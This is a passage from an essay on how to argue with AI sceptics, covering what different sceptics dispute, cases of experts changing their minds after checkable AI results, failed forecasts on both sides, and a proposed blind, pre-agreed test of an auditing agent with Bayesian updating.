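His reply shows which parts of the essay a hostile reader accepted. Ptacek had described giving an AI model the logs from a computer fault and watching it find, within seconds, a problem his team had been complaining about for months. The Ludicity writer found this believable and had had similar experiences. He also watched videos of people programming with AI and thought it looked useful for some tedious problems. But he rejected a quotation from an unnamed friend of Ptacek's, who said that colleagues not using AI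 seemed to be standing still. One angry reply can't show what would work on other sceptics, but this one accepted some of the specific evidence while rejecting the boast.

He also suggested a way for sceptics to change their minds without disowning what they said before. A reader who tells the columnist "you were right about last year's agents, and I think this year's are different" is asking her to add to her record rather than retract it. Franklin corrected people in much the same way. The reader should say this only if he believes it, and he shouldn't pretend her column was right if it was wrong when she wrote it.

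### Writing for the onlookers

Ptacek might reply that all this misses the point. After hundreds of comments on his essay, he wrote that he wanted to disrupt a stale and uninformed argument, not necessarily to persuade the sceptics. Newton's essay also makes more sense if persuading sceptics wasn't its aim. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, summarised it as arguing that the first camp was immune to evidence, and there would be little point in offering evidence to people it can't move.

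Schmid and Werner's results partly support this defence. A hostile correction helped onlookers more than silence did, so an expert who loses her temper can still do some good. But a neutral correction did at least as well on average, so hostility is only worth using if it brings some other benefit. The obvious one is attention. Ptacek's essay drew 695 comments on the forum Hacker News within two hours.

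Two of the four experiments compared a neutral correction, a hostile correction and no correction. In both, the hostile correction had about four fifths of the neutral one's effect on attitudes, so it would need about a quarter more readers to have the same total effect. A provocative title could easily attract that many, but the extra readers may be people who already agree and enjoy the fight. Misinformation can also gain attention by being provocative. Personal attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic left some scientists less willing to speak in public, and onlookers are worse off when well-informed people on either side go quiet.

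Someone who writes privately to a columnist can't excuse disrespect as a way to inform onlookers, because nobody else will read the letter. If he publishes his records instead, he can criticise the columnist's claims as sharply as the evidence allows without guessing at her motives, and if she is wrong, onlookers will still learn that.

Sceptics insult enthusiasts too. The Ludicity writer called Ptacek's ethics "trash-tier" and said that executives who force their staff to use AI were either stupid or chasing share prices and investors' money. Other critics call AI's supporters gullible or dishonest, but resent enthusiasts who make the same guesses about critics' knowledge and motives. Willison (2023) posted a passage warning that critics who call AI useless lose all credibility with people who have found it useful. The columnist's correspondent is one of those people. If she writes in her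 next column that only fools and salesmen believe in agents, he may stop reading before he reaches her point about auditors.

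## What do AI sceptics dispute, and what has changed their minds?

If the columnist's reader answers her doubts about auditors with records about programmers, every fact in his letter may be true without resolving her doubts. Arguments about AI often fail this way because the word "sceptic" covers people who dispute quite different things. Riley sorted sceptics into eight groups, mostly by who they are, such as teachers or artists. Sorting them by what they dispute is more useful to someone hoping to change their minds, since that determines which evidence is relevant.

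| What is in dispute | What a sceptic might say | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| **What AI can do at best** | "It can't do original research." | One confirmed success |
| **How reliably it does it** | "It gets things wrong too often." | The share of successes on a fixed set of tasks |
| **Whether it raises productivity** | "Checking its work takes longer than doing mine." | Time spent with and without it, failures included |
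| **How fast it is improving** | "Progress is about to stall." | The same tests repeated on newer systems, and dated forecasts |
| **Whether the business pays** | "The companies will never earn back what they spend." | Revenue, costs and debts |
| **Whether people should use it** | "It exploits other people's work." | Facts about its effects, and a judgement about what matters |

The columnist's complaint that agents need constant correction is mostly about reliability, so a story about one astonishing success wouldn't contradict it.

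### What AI can do, and how often it does it

A claim that AI can't do something at all is the easiest to refute, because one success is enough. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI systems produced a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had said that AI would never contribute to mathematics at this level was wrong, however often it fails at other things.

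Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. In a declaration quoted by Mind Matters, mathematicians warned that AI companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and that their publicity can misleadingly treat particular mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning. That incentive is a reason to be careful about what a computer-checked proof implies for auditing, though not to doubt the proof itself.

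To judge reliability, people also need to know about the failures. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to more than 100 open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Henry Wilton complained that the company hadn't shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. A hundred solutions would be equally good evidence of the model's best work whether they came from 150 attempts or 10,000, but people would have very different expectations about the next problem.

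The same month, a group of physicists published the results of testing AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, according to the physicists' description, quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026). The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. However, the physicists chose problems with verifiable answers, which much professional work doesn't have.

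Sceptics sometimes shift from one dispute to another. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium Prize problem as the time to panic. He complains that people now respond to each new feat by saying that nobody ever denied it was possible, and then name a harder one. Someone who does this can never be shown to be wrong. But a sceptic who moves from "it can't" to "it can't reliably" may have settled one question and gone on to the next, if she admits that her answer to the first has changed.

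### One jackpot and the average

In arguments about AI and productivity, one person often offers a success story while another makes a claim about the average. In *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, published in January, the software developer Glyph (2026) sets rules for anyone who wants to dispute Glyph's criticisms of AI, including a ban on impressive examples. Glyph accepts that AI models sometimes do impressive things, but thinks they probably lower productivity overall. Glyph compares the examples to a picture of a slot machine hitting the jackpot, which can be real even though players lose money on average.

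Suppose a programmer gives an agent ten tasks. It succeeds at one, saving her five hours, and fails at nine, each of which takes her an hour to check and clear up. Overall, she has lost four hours. Fifty programmers with the same experience could send Glyph fifty true stories about saving five hours, and Glyph would still be right.

In general, if *p* is the share of tasks at which the agent succeeds, *g* the hours that a success saves and *c* the hours that a failure costs, then

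average gain per task = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The gain is positive only when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*g* + *c*), which in this example is one sixth. If the next model succeeds at two tasks in ten instead of one, the programmer gains two hours instead of losing four. A true claim about productivity can therefore become false within a year, even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

This creates a difficulty for another rule, which is not to tell Glyph to "just" use a better or more recent model. Being told this is irritating because it presumes ignorance, and enthusiasts said it about earlier models too. But when the dispute is about an average, the newest model's performance is what matters. Glyph does leave room for such evidence, allowing anecdotes about using AI if the teller explains how they are compensating for the biases that AI use tends to cause, and asking people to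 measure what they can.

The fifty job records are better evidence than a jackpot because the firm recorded every job, including those that went badly. However, they show whether managers accepted the results but not how long they spent checking them, so they don't answer Glyph's question.

Personal impressions don't answer the question either. Glyph describes a terrible experience with AI as a productivity tool. Craig Costello (2026), in *I thought maths was my superpower. Then AI changed everything*, calls the gains "extraordinary". (He is a professor at Queensland University of Technology, not the Costello who studied conspiracy theories.) Both could be right about their own work. A randomised trial would show the average effect for the people, tasks and models in it, but its result would start to go out of date as soon as a better model appeared.

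### Accepting the direction and doubting the speed

Someone can accept everything AI has done so far and still be sceptical about what comes next. Williams writes that many people in AI and AI safety expect AI to do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. They expect this to lead quickly to systems far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. They think those systems will transform the world soon afterwards, perhaps producing a century of technological progress in a decade.

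The people Williams calls responsible sceptics accept the direction of each prediction but doubt its speed and scale. They expect AI to speed up AI research and change society more gradually than predicted, and they expect its abilities to remain more uneven. They don't call today's systems fancy auto-complete, deny abilities the systems have, or confidently predict that progress is about to stop. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among them, and is broadly sympathetic to their view.

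The best-known evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people. According to Williams, that length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months means growing about elevenfold in two years, while doubling every three and a half months means growing more than a hundredfold. People who agree that the length is increasing can therefore still have very different expectations for 2028.

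The programmer and blogger Dan Luu, who dismisses claims that AI isn't improving, considers METR's benchmark misleading and thinks people would do better to rely on their impressions. The benchmark also has little bearing on the columnist's complaint, because when a system fails at half of its longest tasks, someone still has to find out which ones it failed.

A more general reason for doubt is that huge, sudden changes are rare, so a prediction of the largest and fastest one in history needs strong evidence. Williams accepts this, but he thinks none of the arguments for scepticism is decisive, and that sceptics therefore have to allow that their opponents may be right. On his account, a new proof would do little to persuade a responsible sceptic, since she already agrees that AI can prove things. She would learn more from evidence about whether progress is speeding up, or how quickly new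 abilities change what firms and governments do.

### Disputes about money and ethics

A company can go bankrupt selling something that works, so doubts about the AI business are separate from doubts about the technology. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two people bet on a crash by the end of 2026, which they defined using the reported revenue of three prominent AI companies. The one who expected a crash would receive $25,000 if it happened and pay $5,000 if it didn't. At those odds, betting on a crash makes sense only for someone who thinks its probability is above one in six. The other bettor has already asked for his money. Even if he has won, the companies could still fail later.

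Predictions about the wider economy are also hard to turn into fair tests. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, considers a sceptic's offer to bet that AI won't upend the economy by February 2029. The sceptic wins only if every condition on a list holds, including that no occupational category in the official US statistics loses half its jobs. Kling points out that the sceptic could lose because a tiny category shrank that much. He gives the sceptic about a 60% chance of winning, but adds that this doesn't mean he shares the man's scepticism about AI.

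Ethical objections may even grow stronger as AI improves. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They say that AI models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but object to how AI companies are behaving. Wilton reacts similarly in Proofs and Prompts, arguing that OpenAI's models learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made freely available, and that releasing so many results at once damages a community that relies on open problems to guide its work. Showing him another solved problem would therefore only add to his concerns.

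Glyph treats whether AI is effective and whether using it is right as separate questions. People may discuss only the first, and if they win that argument, they don't also have to show that using AI is right. But Glyph won't talk to people who scoff at the idea of having any ethical limits. A persuader who treats an ethical objection as a mistake about what AI can do probably misunderstands what the objector believes.

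### What came before each change of mind

Some sceptics have publicly explained why they changed their minds. Their accounts are more useful when they had recorded their earlier view precisely, as people do when they bet.

In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own that he judged as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field. He would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won, so the bet made sense only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25%. He conceded in August 2026. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he changed his mind because of developments including OpenAI's announcement that its Astra model had produced significant new results on long-standing problems. AI still hadn't met the terms of the bet, but he expected it to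 do so very soon.

Litt also explained which parts of his reasoning had failed. In 2025 he had noticed that the models knew far more mathematics than any person and yet weren't doing good research, so he concluded that they lacked some important skills. Some of those skills were easier for them to acquire than he expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary because the models' knowledge made up for them. He kept part of his original view, telling Be Giant that the high-quality work AI does is still a small part of what mathematicians do.

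The economist Bryan Caplan's change of mind was quicker and narrower. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT one of his own exams, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. He bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent exams by January 2029. Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

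OpenAI released GPT-4 within three months. It scored 73 on the same exam, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan said that he had expected a C that year and admitted, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He first wondered whether the model had trained on his blog post about the exam, but friends assured him that it hadn't. He then tried an exam from a new course that had no earlier papers. GPT-4 got 74 marks out of 90, the best in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan called it "the real deal" and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched Christ's wounds.

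Caplan marked the answers himself, but he stood to lose money and reputation if the AI did well, so a high mark from him is fairly convincing. He didn't concede the bet when he published the first A, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

Caplan is still sceptical of other claims about AI. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he stakes $5,000 against $1,000 that the world's output won't be either four times its 2024 level or half of it in any year up to 2044. The bet makes sense only if he thinks the chance of such a change is less than about one in six. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says that AI has developed much faster than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the idea that it will cause human extinction. His scepticism isn't necessarily stubborn, because an exam result is strong evidence about exams but only weak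 evidence about the world economy twenty years later.

Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, also began with a disappointing test. cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* recounts that in April 2023 he asked ChatGPT 20 questions, saw it fabricate the chapter structure of a novel, and concluded that it was learning to fake things. In early 2026 he heard that Claude had solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks. In a passage that Willison (2026) posted, Knuth celebrates "this dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and writes that he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

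Knuth's problem was to split the links of a network into round trips that each visit every point once. AI Beat (2026) reports that Claude found a method, that Stappers checked it on every odd size up to 101, and that Knuth then proved it works for all odd sizes above 1. Along the way, random errors forced a restart, Claude needed repeated reminders to record its progress, and it got stuck when it tried another approach. Knuth was still impressed, perhaps because he was judging what the model could do at its best. He said he would have to revise his opinions, but not what his new ones were.

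The reactions in Proofs and Prompts came within days of OpenAI's October results, before mathematicians had time to check most of the proofs. Roman Sauer discovered that a technique he had used in his own work appeared in the solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. He was stunned, and concluded that mathematicians should not retreat into whatever they currently regard as human qualities. Tim Santens said he had thought one of the results was science fiction. Xiaolei Wu found nearly all the major open problems in group theory, Wu's own field, on the list. Wu had tried one of them many times with ChatGPT and had expected such a day to come about a year later. Many of the contributors may never have been sceptics, so their reactions are better evidence that the results surprised mathematicians than that sceptics changed their minds.

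Ken Ono is another mathematician whose confidence was shaken by AI. According to YesPress's *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine*, a research company recruited him to write problems that AI would get wrong, and for the first time he found this hard. Craig Costello changed his mind more gradually. He was relieved when ChatGPT appeared, because he assumed genuinely new discoveries would remain human work. He now uses AI to revisit his old papers and says he has never been more excited about his research.

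The physicists' 50 problems led experts to correct some of their own answers. Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists, wrote in a post quoted by Tabarrok that Astra first scored in the high eighties. When the team looked into its apparent mistakes, Astra's replies repeatedly stated that its answers were right and the experts' were wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations and, in several cases, found subtle errors. As they corrected them, the score rose to 98%.

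That figure may be slightly generous, because the team seems to have concentrated on answers the models disputed and could have missed an error that Astra and an expert shared. Still, people who knew more about the subject than almost anyone accepted the conclusion Astra pressed on them. They could redo the calculation, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust the model.

### Failed forecasts on both sides

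People who change their minds can oversimplify the reasons afterwards, but this is harder to do with forecasts they made in advance. Sceptics have failed to predict some big events. In a 2022 tournament that Williams describes, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

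One miss doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. By Bayes' theorem, the result favours someone who had said 50% over the superforecasters by about 22 to 1. This is a strong reason to prefer that person's view of AI and mathematics, but not necessarily of AI and the economy. Williams also mentions that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. That is impressive, though people are more likely to remember a scenario that came true than the many that didn't.

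Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (September 2026) examines the forecasts of Zitron, whom Luu calls the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. In a 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also said that the forecast of 500 million users for Google's Gemini app was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job. Gemini had 750 million users by the end of the year in question.

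Luu objects to Zitron's confidence as much as to his errors. Saying that a forecast is absurd enough to fire a chief executive over implies near certainty, and claims made with near certainty should rarely turn out wrong. Luu also quotes Zitron saying in December 2024 that AI products had barely changed for over a year, and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Together, these statements imply that AI hardly improved between late 2023 and early 2026, although Zitron has since acknowledged limited improvements.

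The review has weaknesses, and Luu admits several. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions and read the posts it linked to, rather than everything Zitron had written. He wrote the review when he was tired and thinks it almost certainly contains errors. He also left out predictions that were nearly bound to come true, which makes Zitron's record look worse, though he has a good reason. One such prediction was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised more money, so the prediction was correct, but it would have been correct for almost any company that was losing money.

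Enthusiasts have made similar mistakes. Luu had earlier checked the predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers say that 86% of them came true, and put the figure at 7%. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil had predicted that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Luu rightly adds that one side's failures don't excuse the other's.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, expected AI to displace radiologists. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton now admits his predictions about jobs were wrong, and that AI has made workers more productive without eliminating their jobs. Hinton's prediction depended on AI learning to read scans well and on hospitals then needing fewer doctors. Hospitals might need just as many doctors even if AI reads scans well, so his mistake is a reason to be careful about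 inferring what will happen to jobs from what AI can do. It is much weaker evidence that AI can't do the work.

Some people who bet against fast AI progress have later bet on it. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu argued that another writer had strongly overstated the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years, and they offered to bet against fast progress. Both conceded in 2023. By then Barnett had already made his bet with Caplan, and Besiroglu later bet against Litt. The bet's dated terms forced both men to notice that they had been wrong, which an argument without a deadline might never have done.

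### Own problem, own test, checkable answer

The people who changed their minds seem to have done so after seeing AI succeed at a problem they knew well, with an answer they could check. They often ran the test themselves. Some cases fit this pattern better than others.

| Who | Whose problem | Who ran the test | How they could check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caplan** | His own exams | He did, with a reader's help | By marking it |
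| **Knuth** | His own research problem | Someone else | By proof |
| **Litt** | Other people's open problems | OpenAI | By proof |
| **Sauer** | Other people's, solved with his technique | OpenAI | By proof |
| **Ono** | Problems he wrote | He did | Against a known answer |
| **The physicists** | Problems they wrote | Their own team | By recalculating |

Sceptics don't seem to need to run the test themselves, since Knuth, Litt and Sauer all reacted to work that others had done. Like the rest, they knew enough to see how hard the problem was, and they or someone they trusted could check the answer.

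A checkable answer matters partly because readers need to trust its source much less, and the two readers of the AI laboratory's announcement differed in how much they trusted the source. A computer-checked proof is very unlikely to exist if the claim is false, whoever publishes it. People who trust the laboratory to very different degrees should therefore end up similarly confident in the claim, provided they trust the check.

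A checkable answer doesn't persuade everyone. In *Mathocalypse*, Stewartson (2026) said of the same wave of results that companies had worked out how to "brute force" certain proofs by having thousands of chatbots try combinations of existing ideas until one worked. This doesn't fit Sauer's view that the solutions using his technique were deeply creative, and a proof found by trying many combinations is still a proof. But Stewartson also called the results potentially valuable, and his main complaint was about the people who control the technology, which better evidence about mathematics would not address.

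The pattern doesn't show how often this kind of experience changes people's minds, because journalists like to print the stories of people who convert. If 1,000 sceptics tried AI on their own work and 950 were unimpressed, the other 50 could still supply plenty of articles. Glyph, for example, tried it and remained a critic. Most of the cases also come from mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check and AI has improved very quickly, so it is hard to know whether the easy checking or the rapid improvement persuaded people. In a field where answers are harder to check, such as auditing, a sceptic might try AI on her own files and still be unsure whether it had done well.

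The cases also don't show that trying AI makes people more favourable to it. Caplan became more sceptical after his first test, which used his own exam and marking, and Knuth did after asking his 20 questions in 2023. Both men later changed their minds mainly because the systems had improved. Caplan's case shows this most clearly, because he marked two models' answers to the same exam within about three months and gave the older model a D and the newer one an A. His method lowered his opinion of a weak system and raised his opinion of a strong one, as a good test should.

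Such a test is much less informative about future systems. Caplan was right in January 2023 that ChatGPT was a poor economics student, but wrong to expect only a C from its successors that year. In 2025, Litt thought people were greatly exaggerating what the models could do. He still thinks they were, but says many of those claims have since come true. Both men judged the systems in front of them fairly well but misjudged how fast the next ones would improve. A single test could not have shown them the rate of improvement, though Caplan saw it when he gave the same exam again.

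## How should one argue with a capability sceptic?

Most of the sceptics who changed their minds did so after AI solved a problem they understood and gave an answer they could check. The columnist's reader can't guarantee her that experience, but he can propose a test that would either provide it or show that he is wrong. Nobody has compared the full procedure below with an ordinary letter, and some steps have much better support than others.

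| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Establish exactly what the sceptic claims | Practical judgement |
| 2. Ask what result would count against the claim | Inferred from experiments |
| 3. Say what would change one's own mind | Inferred from experiments |
| 4. Let the sceptic choose the task | Inferred from experiments |
| 5. Fix the test and the scoring beforehand | Supported by experiments, though on hiring |
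| 6. Show every result, failures included | Practical judgement |
| 7. State one's conclusion, confidence and interests once | Supported by experiments for the conclusion, practical judgement for the rest |
| 8. Leave time to reconsider, without demanding a public concession | Inferred from experiments |

### Finding a result that would matter

*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The columnist and her reader might likewise disagree about what counts as professional work, how often agents fail at it, why they fail, or whether firms ought to use them. A count of passes and failures bears mainly on how often agents fail. Before answering the columnist, the reader can restate her claim in his own words and ask whether she accepts his version.

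He can then ask what result would count against it. A result they both expect is of little use. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the pessimist put the chance of a crash at about 25% and the optimist at about 4%. No crash would therefore favour the optimist's view by less than 1.3 to 1 (96% to 75%), while a crash would favour the pessimist's by about 6 to 1.

The wager that Kling discussed has a similar weakness. The writer Freddie deBoer offered it to the blogger Scott Alexander, and chose economic measures because they are more or less objective. *zeshen's Shortform* lists some of the terms. For deBoer to win, US unemployment must be no higher than 18% in February 2029, and output must be no more than 35% above its level three years earlier. But Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives only a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs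 by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. Someone with those views could expect deBoer to win, so losing the bet would hardly show that they were wrong.

People can predict, at least roughly, how a result would affect their beliefs. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) describes how some of the 1,096 psychologists studied predicted how much various possible replication results would change their beliefs. When they saw the real results a year or more later, their beliefs changed about as much as they had predicted. The study was of psychologists, so it is an inference that a columnist could predict her own reactions as well as they did.

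The reader should answer the same question himself. If no number of failures would change his mind, his fifty records aren't why he holds his view. Answering first may also make the sceptic more willing to answer, since one person's receptiveness can make the other more receptive.

### Agreeing the test before anyone runs it

If the columnist chooses the task, her reader can't pick the one kind of work he knows agents do well. Having the choice may also make her less resistant, because people felt less threatened by advice when they could choose among several actions. But she might pick the twenty strangest jobs she can find. To avoid this, she could choose a large pool of ordinary jobs and draw twenty at random.

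The sceptic and the person arguing with them should agree on how to score the results before either sees any. The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen showed why in *Constructed Criteria*, which reports three studies of job discrimination. Participants chose between men and women for jobs that are stereotypically male or female. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender happened to have, rather than describing the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to criteria before learning each applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

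People can change the standard to suit the result when testing AI, as they can in hiring, though the two are very different. The columnist could do this without noticing. If the agent's figures were right, she might decide that auditing is really about judging clients' honesty, and if they were wrong, her reader might dismiss the mistakes as trivial.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows how much the two sides of a bet have to settle. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on US output per person growing by at least 15% within a year at some point before 2034. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. Moll proposed measuring growth from the previous peak, so that he couldn't lose because of a rebound from a recession. MacAskill proposed counting only human beings in the population figure, so that he couldn't lose because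 official statistics had started counting AI systems as people. The terms also specify which official estimate decides a close result, and they rule out reopening a settled bet after later revisions. But they leave the choice of a neutral arbiter until later, when the two sides may find it harder to agree.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars what they had learned from running studies with people who disagreed with them. The scholars recommended written agreements and a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter deliberately analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which.

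A persuader can also let the sceptic judge the result. In Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky about world output, Caplan himself decides who has won. A sceptic has little reason to dispute her own verdict, but she might find it hard to rule against herself. Using markers who don't know whose work they are reading avoids that problem.

The reader should report every result, including the failures. This may make his case a little less persuasive, but the columnist can't use a list of successes to estimate how often agents fail.

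### His view, and time for hers

He should then say what he concludes, how sure he is and what he stands to gain. The experiments support stating the conclusion. Disclosing his confidence and interests is a matter of judgement, though both help her decide how much weight to give his opinion. He needs to state his conclusion only once, because repeating it puts pressure on her without adding evidence.

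After that he should leave her alone for a while. People who have already stated an opinion tend to defend it when asked to justify it, so if he demanded an immediate answer, she would probably defend hers. Alexander writes in his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* that he has changed his mind about various things, but never in a single moment. When he argued against voting for Donald Trump, several of Trump's supporters told him he had shifted some of their views but not their decision.

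A public concession is a lot to ask, even of people who volunteer to have their ideas tested. Isch and colleagues don't know of any joint study by opponents in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat. But if the columnist changes her mind and says nothing, her readers will still believe the old column. The two of them can agree at the start that either may publish the results, so that her readers can learn what happened whether or not she announces that she was wrong.

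### An agreement with the columnist

Suppose she answers his first letter by saying that software is the easy case, because an agent can run its code to see whether it works, but nobody can check an audit that way.

He replies that she may be right, and asks whether she means that agents can't do an auditor's work at all or that they get it wrong too often to be trusted. He also asks her to imagine 20 jobs that would each take an auditor about a day. How many would an agent have to get right before she stopped writing that agents need constant correction?

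"Too often to trust," she writes. "I'd expect four. If it managed twelve, I'd stop saying it. What would change your mind?"

"I'd guess fourteen," he answers, "though I'm much less sure than I am about software. If it managed fewer than eight, I'd stop suggesting that my records are any guide to auditors. I also chose this agent for my firm, so I'd like it to do well."

They then agree on these terms:

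- The columnist chooses an audit firm, which supplies 100 finished jobs with the clients' names removed. Chance picks 20 of them.
- One named version of the agent attempts each job once, with the documents the original auditor had and no human help.
- Two auditors from another firm mark 40 pieces of work: the agent's 20 and the first drafts that human auditors wrote at the time. All 40 have the same layout, and the markers don't know who produced which.
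- A piece passes if both markers would sign it off after no more than half an hour of corrections. They also record how long they spent checking it.
- Both correspondents receive all 40 results. Neither can drop a job afterwards, and either can publish the full set.

The human drafts show how hard the test is. If the agent passes 16 times and the auditors pass 17, the agent did about as well as they did. If the auditors pass all 20, the agent is still behind them. The checking times help show whether the agent saves any work, which Glyph's rules for arguing about AI rightly treat as something to measure.

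The markers might recognise the agent's prose despite the shared layout. The correspondents can check this by asking the markers to guess who wrote each piece. If they usually guess correctly, they weren't marking blind, and their opinions of AI may have affected the scores. The test would also be expensive. A version with five jobs and one marker would cost much less, but chance would affect the result more.

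### What 16, 10 and 4 passes should do

How far a result should move each of them depends on how much they think they already know, so they should write that down too. Suppose both treat their existing knowledge as equivalent to having seen ten jobs. The columnist expects a 20% pass rate, which is like having already seen 2 passes in 10. Her reader expects 70%, which is like having seen 7. After the test, each adds the real results to the imaginary ones.

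If *m* is someone's estimate beforehand, *w* the number of jobs it is worth, and *k* the number of passes in *n* new jobs, then

new estimate = (*w* × *m* + *k*) ÷ (*w* + *n*).

This rule follows from Bayes' theorem if they describe their uncertainty about the pass rate in one standard way. With 16 passes, for example, the columnist's new estimate is (2 + 16) ÷ 30, or 60%.

| Passes out of 20 | Columnist (20% before) | Her reader (70% before) |
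|---|---|---|
| **16** | 60% | 77% |
| **10** | 40% | 57% |
| **4** | 20% | 37% |

Both give the new jobs twice as much weight as what they knew before, so the gap between them should shrink from 50 points to about 17 whatever happens. Which of them has to move further depends on the result.

Sixteen passes is well above the twelve she named, so she should stop writing that agents need constant correction, at least in this kind of auditing. Her estimate rises only to 60% because she still has the reasons for doubt she had before the test. His rises by just 7 points, but he now has direct evidence about auditors and no longer has to guess from software. The agent still failed four of the jobs, and a firm that used it would have to find out which ones.

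Ten passes out of 20 is the result most likely to start a new argument, because she could write that half the agent's work was unusable and he could boast that it had done half an auditor's job. Neither of them predicted it well, and both were too confident. If her estimate of 20% were right, the agent would pass ten or more jobs fewer than 3 times in 1,000. If his estimate of 70% were right, it would pass ten or fewer about 5 times in 100. She should double her estimate to 40%, and he should cut his to 57%. Neither has promised to withdraw anything at this result, because it falls between his threshold of eight and hers of twelve.

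Experts also find mixed results hard to interpret. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) showed researchers the results of four experiments that tested the same theory. The researchers believed the theory more when more of the experiments had found a statistically significant effect, but many underestimated the evidence for it when at least one result was significant. The article's summary originally said "overestimate", which van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2025) corrected in *Correction*.

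Four passes is what the columnist predicted, so her estimate stays at 20%. She should hold it more firmly, because it now rests on the equivalent of 30 jobs instead of ten. Her reader's estimate falls to 37%. Four is also below the eight he named, so he should stop using his records in arguments about auditors, though they are still equally good evidence about software.

If the columnist thinks her years of reporting count as much as evidence from 40 jobs, 16 passes should raise her estimate only to 40%. That can be reasonable if she states this weighting before the test, but if she states it only after seeing the result, she has changed the standard.

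Twenty jobs is also a small sample. If the agent passes 16, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 58% to 92%. The interval is about 30% to 70% for ten passes and 8% to 42% for four. The test wouldn't show how the next version will do, so the two of them could agree to repeat it on 20 fresh jobs from the same pool when that version appears.

### How far has structured disagreement moved people?

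In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design and run a study together. Nyhan and Reifler, who had reported a backfire effect, did this with Wood and Porter, who had failed to find it. According to the Slate Star Codex essay, all four helped to design a larger study and checked the results independently. They found that fact-checks generally didn't backfire, and they all publicised the result.

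Such a clear outcome seems unusual. Of the scholars Isch and colleagues questioned, about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Five thought their opponents should have changed their beliefs more. Nobody reported that the results had favoured the other side. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

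These scholars came from projects that had been published or were close to it, which probably makes adversarial collaboration look more successful than it is. But the evidence may have justified only small changes of mind. An arbiter of several projects said the results tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

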